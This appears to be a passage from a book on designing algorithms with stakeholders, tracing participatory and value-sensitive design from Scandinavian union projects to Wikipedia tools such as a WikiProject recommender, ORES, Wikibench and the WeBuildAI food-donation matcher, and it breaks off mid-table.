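Participatory design grew out of a research plan that failed. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to investigate the computer systems that employers used to plan and control factory work. As Pelle Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design*, the researchers first meant to study a few of these systems, survey the union's goals and turn them into demands. They had copied this plan from research for managers, who had spent decades discussing what they wanted from planning systems. The union had hardly discussed the subject and had no clear goals to survey, and its members could not apply the findings to their daily work.

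The researchers then let the people they were studying lead the work. Union members at four workplaces formed groups, chose problems they all knew from the shop floor, and called on the researchers for help. The groups met at least twice a week for two or three hours. One group evaluated a production information system while the company was still developing it. The project led to a national agreement in April 1975, which obliged managers to tell union representatives about new computer systems, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect.

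The metalworkers had to learn about planning systems before they could have a considered view of them, so a better survey would not have made the first plan work. The admissions panel that had to choose between Grace and Hugo, by contrast, might already have had a goal that questions could bring out.

The Swedish project DEMOS followed in 1975. One of its sites was a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the state railway was introducing a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups interviewed the repair workers about how they did their jobs, split the jobs into small steps, and combined the steps with a database of timings from several big companies. The computer then produced instructions, such as to fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position and remove a cotter pin.

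The union first asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. After discussing it, both sides decided that the timings mattered less than the risk that a computer would take over the planning and leave the workers with less skilled jobs. The union's own investigation found that repair workers lost too much time looking for tools and spare parts. ISA-KLAR took the existing work as its pattern, as a model trained on past decisions does, and timing each step more accurately would not have reduced the time lost to these searches.

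Management agreed to halt the system and let small groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a technician, plan an alternative. The groups proposed that everyone should learn every task and that teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist who checked the proposals made only minor changes. A 1988 report found that the union's ideas still influenced the repair shop. But the shop also had a new managing director who largely agreed with those ideas, so it is hard to tell how much DEMOS achieved by itself.

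### UTOPIA and the cardboard printer

Unions learned from these projects that they could change little by bargaining over systems that others had already designed. In 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and a group of Swedish and Danish researchers therefore set out to design new technology themselves. They called the project UTOPIA, an acronym in the Scandinavian languages for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. It dealt with page make-up and image processing at newspapers. *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, reports that five union members took part.

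At the time, typographers made up pages by cutting out columns of text with a knife and arranging them with headlines and pictures. The researchers began by interviewing them and drawing diagrams of existing and future systems, but Ehn (1992) admits in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that this was not very successful. He explains why using the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's contrast between knowing the height of Mont Blanc, which is easy to state, and knowing how a clarinet sounds, which is hard to put into words. Typographers could easily state the order in which they placed text and headlines, but they had to demonstrate their sense of a well-balanced page.

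So the researchers built mock-ups, which were rough, non-working models of the future equipment. They made computer mice out of wood and pasted sequences of pictures on the wall to represent what a screen would show. A typographer could sit at a mock-up and act out making up a page. He could point out that the screen needed to be big enough for a full two-page spread, and demonstrate what he meant by "cropping" a picture. The designers could explain in turn that large, sharp screens were very expensive.

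The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on it. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used when they worked with lead type, so they could work out how a cheap printer would fit into their work.

Zhu and colleagues look to stakeholders for the insight that records lack, so it matters who contributed what here. The designers knew that a laser printer was possible, and the typographers, who had not come up with the idea, knew what it would be good for. Ehn describes the method in general the same way, saying that users understand the work but lack insight into new technical possibilities.

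Ehn calls the underlying problem one of "tradition and transcendence". A design has to build on skills people already have, or they can't use or judge it, but it also has to go beyond those skills, or nothing improves. A word processor, for example, could be designed as an extension of the typewriter or as something entirely new. He thinks the two aims support each other, because people who have mastered the rules of a craft are the ones who can see how to break them well.

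This may be true of gradual improvements, but Ehn concedes that relying on traditional skill can get in the way of revolutionary designs, which may need different skills and users. Experienced workers remember past practice much as an archive records it. Their interests also affect their answers. UTOPIA asked graphic workers what newspapers needed and designed tools for skilled graphic workers. Journalists had their own claims on the new technology, and Ehn feared that conflict between the two professions could be a greater threat to the project's hopes than the newspaper owners were.

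### From complaints to plans

The future workshop is a more general way of producing ideas. Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert developed it in Germany from the 1960s, because they wanted ordinary people to have a say in where technology was going. Krzewińska and Dzimińska (2025), in *Evaluation of a University Project Using the Future Workshop Method*, list later uses in care for the elderly, city planning and support for children whose parents are divorcing. After some preparation, the participants go through three phases:

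1. Critique. They say what is wrong with the present situation. HIIG's *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a manual from a Berlin research institute, recommends starting from people's own subjective concerns.
2. Fantasy. They imagine how things could be if money, law and technology were no obstacle, and nobody may object that an idea is unrealistic. The best ideas go on a pinboard, which Participedia's *Future Workshop* calls an "idea store".
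3. Implementation. They compare the ideas with real conditions, make the most suitable ones more concrete, choose one and agree who will do what, where, when and how.

Suppose the invented college with 2,000 applicants holds a workshop for three assessors, an administrator, four students, two schoolteachers and two people it turned down. In the critique phase, one rejected applicant complains that nobody told her why. A teacher says the form rewards pupils whose schools know how to fill it in, and an assessor admits that he can't tell the middling applicants apart. In the fantasy phase, a student suggests that the college teach every applicant for a month before deciding whom to admit.

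The college can't afford the student's month of teaching. In the implementation phase, the group cuts the idea down to a two-day trial class for 100 people, picked at random from those the panel narrowly rejected, with places for any who do well. The administrator will book rooms for June, and two of the assessors will teach. If somebody had been free to object as soon as the student suggested the month of teaching, the group might never have reached the trial class.

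The college has no record of such a class, and holding one would produce some of the outcome labels that are missing because of the selective labels problem. If 30 of the 100 earn places and pass the course, the college will learn that its panel was turning away capable people. The workshop cannot show this by itself, because it only produces an option that the college still has to test.

Once people have chosen an idea, prototypes help them work out the details. Mackay and Beaudouin-Lafon (2023) describe design as widening the range of possible designs and then narrowing it, and say that prototypes help designers explore that range. A prototype can be a cardboard box or a program that partly works. In cooperative prototyping, a user tries to do real work with an unfinished program while a designer sits beside her. When she gets stuck, they work out what she expected to happen and, if possible,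 change the program on the spot. Muller cites Bødker's influential treatment of such "breakdowns", in which the mismatch between what people expect and what happens guides the next change.

An assessor trying out a new screen for reading applications might try to go back to a form she read ten minutes ago and find that she can't. She may never have mentioned in an interview that she compares applicants, because she does it without thinking, and a log of her final decisions wouldn't show it either.

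### Designing with values in mind

Unions shaped participatory design, whereas value-sensitive design has its roots in ethics. Its early definition of a value was very broad, but Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, put the emphasis on ethics and morality. They divide the work into three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them:

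- A conceptual investigation works out which values are at stake, what they mean and whom the technology will affect.
- An empirical investigation studies the people concerned and the setting, using any of the methods of social science, such as interviews, surveys and experiments.
- A technical investigation examines how an existing technology helps or hinders those values, or designs a new one to support them.

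Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, summarise an example from Kerr and colleagues (2023), *Investigating Employees' Concerns and Wishes Regarding Digital Stress Management Interventions*. The planned tool would help people manage stress at work, partly by using machine learning to estimate their stress levels continuously. For the conceptual part, Kerr and colleagues searched the literature and chose five values: health and well-being, privacy, autonomy, accountability and identity. For the empirical part, they surveyed 170 employees of a Swiss insurance company. The employees were more worried about privacy and accountability when the tool included monitoring by machine learning. They also raised user-friendliness, "integrability" and "digital independence", which were not among the five values. In the technical part, designers turn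 such findings into design requirements.

The example shows how the empirical part can correct the conceptual part, even though a wish for user-friendliness tells us little about morality. The employees cared about things that the researchers had not found in the literature.

Friedman and colleagues also ask designers to justify which stakeholders they include and which they leave out. For the college's scoring model, the indirect stakeholders would include applicants, their teachers, and perhaps the college's graduates' later employers.

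Different people's values often conflict, and so can one person's values. Friedman and colleagues call these conflicts value tensions. Long and colleagues describe two projects that deliberately looked for them. Cenci and colleagues held workshops in Denmark on a phone app that tracks people with dementia, where safety conflicts with privacy. The 41 participants included people with dementia, relatives and care staff. Cagliero and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that clinicians can talk to them in good time about the care they want. They interviewed 17 people and found five conflicts, including one over who should see the prediction. The design team decided, among other things, to make clear that the prediction was only for finding patients who needed this conversation.

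Some tensions appear only after years of use, when it is too late to interview anybody about the design. Designers can think about them in advance by writing a value scenario, a short story about a technology that many people have used for a long time and its effects on direct and indirect stakeholders. A scenario for the college might be set ten years from now, when every college in the country uses the same scoring model. Schools coach their pupils to write what the model rewards, and an applicant rejected by one college can expect rejection from all the others. People in a workshop about this year's admissions might not think of these effects.

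Envisioning Cards serve a similar purpose in a meeting. Each card raises a theme about stakeholders, time, values or widespread use, and suggests a short exercise. A team that draws a card on indirect stakeholders might spend ten minutes listing people who are affected by the college's model but will never see it. But scenarios and cards rely on the designers' imagination, so designers can use them to raise questions about applicants but not to learn what applicants would say.

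### Dams and flows

After collecting proposals and objections, designers can use the "value dams and flows" method to decide which features and policies to include. Miller, Friedman and colleagues used it in 2007 on a corporation's groupware (software for working together). A value dam is a feature or policy that some people strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it even if those people are a small minority. A value flow is one that a large share of people would like for reasons connected with their values, and designers should try to include it.

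Suppose the college surveys its stakeholders about four proposals. It counts a proposal as a dam if at least 10% strongly oppose it. Any other proposal counts as a flow if at least half would like it.

| Proposal | Would like it | Strongly oppose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for every rejection | 78% | 4% | Flow: include |
| Trial classes for narrowly rejected applicants | 56% | 6% | Flow: include |
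| Software that scores filmed interviews | 61% | 22% | Dam: drop |
| Letting applicants see their scores | 41% | 5% | Neither: decide on other grounds |

A majority vote would have approved the filmed interviews. The rule drops them because strong objections from a minority can be a sign of serious harm, and because a system may fail if even a small group refuses to use it.

The rule's results depend heavily on the thresholds and on whom the college asks. If a dam needed 25% opposition, the filmed interviews would go ahead. If assessors made up 12% of the people surveyed and all strongly opposed giving written reasons because of the extra work, they could block a proposal that 78% of people liked. Dams can protect either a vulnerable minority or a comfortable one from the majority, and the percentages don't show which, so somebody has to look at the reasons behind the objections.

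### Power at work and the designer's own values

The two traditions have different purposes but share many techniques. Friedman and colleagues say, for example, that value-sensitive design borrowed the future workshop from participatory design.

The Scandinavian researchers wanted workers to have more power. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Swedish employers and unions ran joint experiments in which workers helped redesign jobs. Ehn reports that managers mainly wanted to solve personnel problems and gain better control of wages, while the unions wanted influence. He and his colleagues concluded that participation was not enough. They rejected the view that conflicts at work come from misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up, and deliberately took the workers' side.

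From January 1977, Swedish law required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes to production, but the employer still decided if the two sides couldn't agree. Prime minister Olof Palme called the act the greatest reform since universal suffrage, but many union members were disappointed by how little it changed in practice.

Value-sensitive design gives the designer a larger role. A team can decide at the start that its system will support privacy, for example, even if no stakeholder has mentioned it. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to be open about both the values they bring to a project and their personal values. Letting designers choose values can protect people who don't take part in the design process, or whom the participants dislike. But philosophers have asked what entitles designers, whom nobody elected, to pick the values.

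Each tradition therefore uses a different premise to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Participatory design relies on the premise that workers should have a say, so a fair negotiation can justify any result it reaches. Value-sensitive design can appeal to the premise that some values matter morally, so a popular result may still be wrong. Neither premise comes from the workshop participants, and a designer who accepts both will sometimes have to choose between them.

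How much power participants get varies a lot between projects. *Bringing Design to Software* reports four measures proposed in 1994 by Tom Erickson of Apple: how directly users deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they can influence, and how much control they have over decisions. The early Scandinavian projects rated high on all four. An interview study for a health app may put users in direct contact with the designers but give them almost no control over decisions.

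In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but ignores their needs. Good intentions don't always prevent it. Bødker and colleagues recall a later project at Denmark's labour inspection service, where they worked with managers and staff together. They admit that they sometimes paid too little attention to the relationships between the two groups, and note "how easily we can all be seduced by a friendly atmosphere".

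### Do the designs turn out better?

There is reasonable evidence that these methods turn up needs and ideas that designers would otherwise miss. The repair workers in Örebro and the Swiss employees are two examples. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano et al., 2026) gives several more from health care. In design sessions, emergency patients and their carers said they wanted real-time information and an active part in working out the diagnosis. Sessions with clinicians revealed that current ways of explaining an AI system's output work poorly for them when they are short of time.

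There is much less evidence that the finished systems are better. UTOPIA contributed to a system called TIPS, which several newspapers tried out, but the manufacturer ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. The manufacturer's lack of money is weak evidence about the quality of the design. Bødker and colleagues regard the methods and the workers' new knowledge, more than the software, as the main results. They also say that in the early 1980s production did not change and work did not become more rewarding.

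Bødker and colleagues report that by 2000, production had changed in the direction the workers had suggested two decades earlier, productivity had risen and top managers supported the change. This suggests that the workers had been right about how to improve their work. But in the meantime the unions had grown weaker and computers had become far cheaper and easier to use, and Bødker and colleagues ask which of these things made the difference.

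Friedman and colleagues found more than 3,500 works that used the phrase "value-sensitive design" by October 2017. A review by Long and colleagues suggests that far fewer apply it to AI for health care. They searched the medical database PubMed for work from 2022 to January 2024, found 819 publications, considered 70 in full and kept nine. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two reached the prototype stage. Most dealt with values that concern individuals or professional practice, such as trust and autonomy, and paid little attention to equity or justice.

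De Masi and colleagues cite the drop from 819 papers to nine as a sign of how little health-care AI uses these methods. But the 819 were all the results of a broad search for AI, design and values, including papers unrelated to health care, so the ratio doesn't measure how common the methods are in that field. On the other hand, Long and colleagues accepted studies conducted without any knowledge of value-sensitive design if they contained elements of it, so nine seems to overstate its use.

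In Long and colleagues' summary, none of the nine studies compared a system designed with stakeholders against one designed without them. One found that AI support made doctors more accurate at spotting skin cancer in images, but this doesn't show whether involving stakeholders in the design helped. There is a similar lack of evidence for future workshops. Participedia's page on the method has a section for outcomes and effects, but it contains only a request for someone to fill it in.

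A fair test of design workshops would give two teams the same problem and budget. One would spend part of the budget on workshops, and the other would spend that part on better data or more testing. The test would be expensive, and people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a better system, which is often what the workshop is supposed to find out. Reductions in missed court dates are easy to compare, but it is harder to compare a repair shop where teams plan their own work with one where a computer plans it, unless both sides already agree how much the workers' independence is worth.

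These methods also require a lot of effort from participants. Ehn found that most users thought design work was boring, sometimes so boring that they gave up. He cites the management thinker Russell Ackoff, who held that participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants, is likely to lead to action, and is fun. Those who stay to the end may be unusually patient or feel unusually strongly about the subject.

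It is also hard to turn people's ideas into a working system, a problem Zhu and colleagues tried to address with their five steps for algorithms. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, met this problem when they asked members of the public to imagine AI agents, programs that act on people's behalf. In two workshops, 14 people, including priests, students and retirees, finished stories about such agents and built models of them from Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings. They produced 14 models, each with its own story.

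Schneiders and colleagues then held a third workshop, where 43 people from government, industry and charities placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and judged whether they would work. This gave first impressions of what was feasible, but the researchers say they still need a structured way to develop the ideas with experts. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the models were not there to explain them.

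## What happened when the method was tried on Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors organise some of their work through WikiProjects, groups that look after the articles on one subject, such as medicine, films or military history. New editors can go to a project for help and collaborators. There were once about 2,157 projects, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members. More than 38,000 people registered as editors in an average month, so the projects had plenty of potential members but no easy way to find them. Zhu and colleagues built a tool that recommends suitable newcomers to the people who run the projects, and used it to try out value-sensitive algorithm design. The method has five steps:

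1. Understand the stakeholders. Designers find out who will use the algorithm, whom its results will affect and what these people want.
2. Choose algorithms that suit what they want, and build prototypes.
3. Decide how to work with the community, including how to recruit participants and collect feedback.
4. Put the prototypes into use and keep improving them in response to feedback.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithms, whether the algorithms solve the problem accurately, and how they affect the community.

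### What the organisers wanted

The tool had three stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. To learn about the organisers, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. They relied on earlier studies for the newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole.

The replies showed that organisers wanted new members, but also revealed two tensions. Organisers tended to prefer people with some experience. One explained that editors who had already made several dozen edits about video games were used to Wikipedia's complicated rules. But Wikipedia as a whole was shrinking because beginners kept leaving, and beginners probably need a project's help the most.

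The other tension was over how to tell whether someone would fit in. Organisers mostly looked for an interest in the subject, and one member of the military history project wrote that contact with its members was not enough. But an earlier study of 15 years of records from over a thousand projects found that newcomers did well if they had either a strong interest in the subject or strong personal ties to members.

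Organisers also insisted on sending the invitations themselves. One wrote that the point was to help editors, "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". Organisers wanted to see each candidate's editing record and the reason for the recommendation before deciding whom to invite.

### Four algorithms

Zhu and colleagues followed a version of the value dams and flows method, so they dropped automatic invitations because some organisers strongly opposed them. Where stakeholders disagreed, the researchers built several versions and ran them side by side. They considered editors who had made at least five edits in the past month and had never edited the project's own page. Those with fewer than 100 edits in total counted as inexperienced and those with 100 to 999 as experienced. The tool ranked the two groups separately because experienced editors might otherwise have crowded out inexperienced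 ones.

Four algorithms produced the rankings:

- The rule-based algorithm counts a candidate's recent edits to articles on the project's subject.
- The category-based algorithm describes the candidate and the project by 12 numbers each, one for each of Wikipedia's broadest categories, and measures how similar the two sets are.
- The bonds-based algorithm counts how often the candidate has written on the personal discussion pages of the project's members.
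- The co-edit-based algorithm compares the articles a candidate has edited with those that members have edited. If two people have edited a and b articles, and c of these are the same, their similarity is c / (√a × √b).

Suppose a newcomer has edited 25 articles and shares 20 of them with a member who has edited 400. Their similarity is 20 / (5 × 20) = 0.2. If the member had edited only 36 articles, it would be 20 / (5 × 6) = 0.67. Dividing by the square roots of the two article counts prevents a member who edits everything from seeming similar to everyone.

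The researchers wrote the rules for these algorithms themselves, so none of the algorithms learned from labels. The tool therefore didn't copy past decisions about whom to invite, but it still depended on historical data because every rule works on records of past edits.

Wikipedia's editors have reasons to distrust outsiders who bring them software. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, introduced an image viewer with defects that hid photographers' names and licences, which led to a fight over who had the right to decide on such changes. The researchers therefore published their plan in advance, let organisers choose whether to take part, and explained the study in the community's newspaper.

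The researchers sent out four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first, organisers pointed out that some candidates had been vandalising articles, so the researchers screened out anyone with a block, a ban or a warning. They also rewrote the tool's explanations to focus on why a person might be useful rather than on research findings. They withdrew the bonds-based and category-based algorithms because some organisers found the reasoning behind them confusing.

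After the second batch, they tightened the matching. For example, the rule-based algorithm now required at least five relevant edits in the past month instead of one. The category-based algorithm returned with a new explanation, but there is no report that the bonds-based one did.

### Ratings, invitations and edits

Twenty-six organisers signed up, and 16 of them, from 18 projects, actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations, gave 229 ratings and sent 100 invitations.

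| Algorithm | Average rating out of 5 | Candidates invited |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit-based | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | 2.33 | 22% |

(The invitation rates average 33%, although 100 out of 385 is only 26%, so they probably cover only the candidates whom organisers rated.)

The simplest algorithm, which was rule-based, did best, and the differences between the other three were not statistically significant. The rule-based algorithm counts recent edits on the organisers' subject, which organisers had already told the researchers they looked for. Its high ratings show that the researchers had understood the organisers, but not that the organisers were right about who would make a good member.

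Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of invitations by comparing each person's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. Activity fell in every group. Among suitable experienced newcomers, those nobody contacted made 62% fewer edits, while those invited by an organiser made 19% fewer. The researchers report this as a 43% increase, but it is a difference of 43 percentage points. In relative terms, the invited newcomers kept more than twice as much of their earlier activity (81% against 38%). The 43-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 74 points.

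Invitations made no apparent difference to inexperienced newcomers, whose edits fell by 81% among those invited and 82% among those not invited. They may have been too new to make use of an invitation. One replied that they couldn't even find the project's page.

The researchers also sent some randomly chosen suitable newcomers a standard invitation from the lead researcher's account, and sent others a short thank-you note. Neither message had a detectable effect on either group. However, the confidence interval for experienced newcomers who got the standard invitation runs from 46 points worse to 36 points better, so the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit.

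### Did the invitations work?

Organisers chose whom to invite and could look through a candidate's past edits first, so they may have picked people who would have stayed active anyway. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest three other possible reasons for the difference: organisers helped the newcomers after inviting them, the organisers' reputation made the invitation flattering, or their personal wording was more persuasive.

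The candidates whom organisers saw but did not invite offer a partial check on selection. If organisers had invited the best people, those left over should have done worse than average. Experienced newcomers in this group cut their edits by 67%, only slightly more than the 62% for people organisers never saw. This appears to be weak evidence against selection.

Suppose that invitations have no effect, that organisers invited 30% of the experienced candidates, and that the candidates as a whole would have kept 38% of their activity. If the invited 30% kept 81%, the rest must have kept

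(38 − 0.3 × 81) / 0.7 ≈ 20%

In fact they kept 33%, but the confidence interval for their difference from the untreated group allows anything from about 10% to 57%. Selection alone could therefore explain the result.

The timing of the measurements may also have favoured the invited group. For people who heard from nobody, the study compared the weeks before and after the day the algorithm assessed them, while for invited people it compared the weeks before and after the invitation. The algorithms tend to pick people who have just been busy, so we should expect their activity to drop soon afterwards. If an organiser waited a few days and then invited someone who was still editing, part of that drop would already have happened.

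Zhu and colleagues propose an experiment that would solve most of these problems. Organisers would list everyone they wanted to invite, and the researchers would decide who received a personal invitation, a standard one, a thank-you note or nothing. If the researchers chose at random, organisers' choices could not explain any differences between the groups.

### Did involving stakeholders help?

Even if the invitations worked, the trial could not show that involving stakeholders in the design had made the tool better. It did not compare the tool with a model trained on past recruitment, such as one that learned whom organisers used to invite or which recruits stayed. It also did not test a version built by programmers who had never spoken to an organiser. Such programmers might well have thought of counting recent edits too.

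Organisers contributed things the designers had missed. They noticed vandals among the first recommendations and stopped the researchers from automating the invitations. The standard messages failed, which fits the organisers' view that automatic invitations are a bad idea. But those messages differed from the organisers' invitations in sender, wording and how the recipients were chosen, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

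The bonds-based algorithm is a more awkward case for the method. Records covering 15 years suggested that newcomers with personal ties to a project do well there. Organisers doubted that such ties were a good sign, some found the algorithm confusing, and the researchers withdrew it after one batch. The record seems to have contained an insight that the organisers lacked. The low invitation rate measures only the organisers' opinion, so finding out who was right would have required inviting these candidates and seeing how long they stayed. Withdrawing the algorithm still made practical sense, because a recommendation that organisers ignore doesn't recruit anyone.

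The newcomers had much less influence than the organisers. Some of those invited wrote back warmly, but only after the tool had been built. Organisers said they preferred experienced editors, but the researchers, drawing on earlier studies, insisted on including newcomers. Organisers went along with this and invited the two groups at nearly the same rate, 34% and 32%. This was a fair compromise between the stakeholders' interests as the researchers understood them, but it brought newcomers no measurable benefit. The organisers may have been right that experienced editors were better people to invite.

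### ORES and the values of Wikipedia's editors

A later study looked at ORES, an algorithm that affects far more people. ORES estimates whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging and whether the editor meant well. Volunteers called patrollers check new edits using software that highlights suspicious ones based on these estimates. ORES went online in July 2015 and covered 42 languages by 2020.

For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people about ORES, including Wikimedia staff, researchers, volunteer programmers and editors. One was Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES and co-wrote both this study and the 2018 paper. The other authors left him out of the analysis to limit his influence on the findings.

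The people interviewed shared five values. They wanted algorithms to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to humans, suit different ways of working, encourage a wide range of editors, and help establish which people and algorithms the community can trust. Smith and colleagues had expected different groups to hold different values, but found no obvious conflicts between them. They admit that newcomers, whose edits are the most likely to be removed, were especially hard to recruit. Interviewing more newcomers might have revealed more disagreement with the patrollers.

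The values conflicted with each other in many ways. Removing a bad edit within seconds protects readers, but it can discourage a beginner who meant well. One programmer suggested leaving some honest mistakes in place for half an hour, or even a day.

Halfaker had faced a similar choice about what information ORES should use. He left out editors' past warnings because he didn't want to judge an edit by its author's "rap sheet". By his estimate, this almost doubled the number of edits that patrollers had to check. In the WikiProject trial, the researchers screened out people with warnings because organisers had complained. A past warning may justify not inviting someone without justifying distrust of everything they write.

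ORES used information about editors' experience. Most poor edits come from new or unregistered users, so Smith and colleagues warn that it may learn to mark down the whole group. This would be unfair to beginners whose edits are good, even if every label in the training data were correct.

Making ORES freely available also had a downside. A programmer on Spanish Wikipedia built Patrobot, a bot that automatically removed any edit ORES scored as more likely to be vandalism than not. At that threshold, about three-quarters of the flagged edits would not be vandalism. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community could not turn it off.

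Smith and colleagues drew 25 recommendations from the interviews, such as letting people choose how certain a model must be before it flags an edit. But they didn't build a revised ORES or test whether the recommendations would improve it. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) presents a related tool that lets editors examine ORES's scores and decide whether they are correct.

### Wikibench and a test against past decisions

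*Wikibench* (2024), by Kuo, Kim and colleagues including Zhu and Halfaker, provides a limited form of the comparison missing from the 2018 trial. It extends the 2018 paper's objection about past decisions to the data used for testing models, because a test like the one at St George's gives a model a higher score for repeating those decisions.

Wikibench lets a community write its own test. While checking edits as usual, patrollers can label an edit as damaging or not, say whether its author meant well, and state how confident they are. Each edit also has a main label, which anyone can change. If people disagree, the system encourages them to discuss the edit until they agree, as they would with the text of an article. It also keeps everyone's individual labels, so disagreement stays visible. Most training data for ORES, by contrast, had come from a separate website where a single volunteer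 labelled each edit.

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. In discussion, editors sometimes supplied knowledge that others lacked. One editor saw nothing wrong with a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee until another, who lived in Singapore, explained that it showed a company logo and broke copyright rules.

Kuo and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on this particular group. They took 90 edits that volunteers had labelled on the older website and had the twelve editors label them again in Wikibench. The new labels differed for 33 edits. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions matched the new labels more often than the old ones. The check was small, but it suggests that a group's considered view can differ from one volunteer's answer in a consistent way.

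The researchers then used the 757 edits to compare two models. ORES had learned from the answers volunteers gave when asked whether an edit was damaging. Revert-Risk, a newer model from the Wikimedia Foundation, had learned from which past edits other people had reverted, or undone. These reverts are decision labels, in the sense used for hiring.

The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. When Revert-Risk's developers had used past reverts as the right answers, their model had done better than ORES in almost every test.

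In one example, somebody had removed vandalism from an article, and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the helpful edit would be undone, but it was the vandal who undid it. A patroller who relied on that prediction would have looked for vandalism in the helpful edit. ORES and the twelve editors both classed the helpful edit as harmless.

This is good evidence that the choice of label can change which model looks better, but weaker evidence that asking people produces better models in general. The two models differed in more than their labels, the test came from only twelve editors, and each model won on the kind of label it had learned from. The editors also warned that their collection did not represent all edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers' answers are themselves records of past human judgment, so the result doesn't rule out learning from such records. It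 supports asking people the relevant question instead of inferring the answer from what they did.

Besides answering the question, the editors rewrote the definition of "damaging". They could not agree whether it was damaging to add links to an article that already had too many, and they concluded that the definition was too vague. Under the new one, an edit that leaves an article neither better nor worse is not damaging. No analysis of the old labels would have produced this rule, because the people who made them had each interpreted "damaging" in their own way.

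Participation of this kind is hard to extend to every community. Models like ORES need volunteers in each language to label edits, and after years of work they covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis, whereas reverts are available wherever people edit. Wikimedia asked users of ORES to move to a new system called Lift Wing, which also hosts the old models. In *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a request on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, the machine-learning team offered Revert-Risk, a model that learned from reverts, as a more precise replacement for ORES's models of damage and good faith. Kuo and colleagues' result suggests that whether it is more precise depends on what counts as the right answer. Still, a small community with no labelled edits may be better off with a model like this than with none.

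Language models may reduce the work of applying a community's definitions, since a community could now write its rules as instructions to a general-purpose model instead of labelling thousands of edits. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system that helps people draft such rules by discussing particular cases, and *Botender* (2025) uses cases to help communities design AI agents together. But *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that writing instructions does not by itself give a community meaningful control over moderation. The twelve editors using Wikibench only discovered that their definition was inadequate when they disagreed about how to apply it to a difficult edit. If a model had applied the original definition for them, they might never have had that disagreement.

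## Can a model of stakeholders' preferences stand in for their participation?

A dozen editors can argue about one difficult edit, but not about every edit on Wikipedia. One way around this is to ask each stakeholder to choose between pairs of cases, then fit a preference model to that person's answers to predict what they would choose in other cases. The system can then count the models' predictions as votes whenever a decision comes up, without asking anybody again.

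### WeBuildAI

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and caterers tell the charity about surplus food, a dispatcher on its staff picks an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

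The charity wanted to send more food to places with greater need. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so this could mean longer drives for volunteers. The researchers asked 23 participants (counting a couple who answered together as one) how to balance need against driving distance: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. No one took part as a client receiving the food. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

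Building the models took several sessions:

1. The researchers chose eight facts about a possible delivery that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood and the time since the organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. A program found the weights that best explained the answers.
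3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor by hand. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model.
4. The fifteen looked at graphs of their two models and at cases where the models disagreed, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules.

The trained model is a weighted sum. Suppose a volunteer's answers imply three points for every 10% of poverty and minus two points for every ten minutes of driving. A pantry with 40% poverty that is 30 minutes away gets 12 − 6 = 6 points. A shelter with 20% poverty that is ten minutes away gets 6 − 2 = 4, so her model ranks the pantry higher.

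When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, under which an organisation gets one point from each model for every organisation that model ranks below it. With five models and three organisations, for example, an organisation that every model ranks first gets ten points.

| Models | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
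|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
| Two models | Shelter | School club | Pantry |

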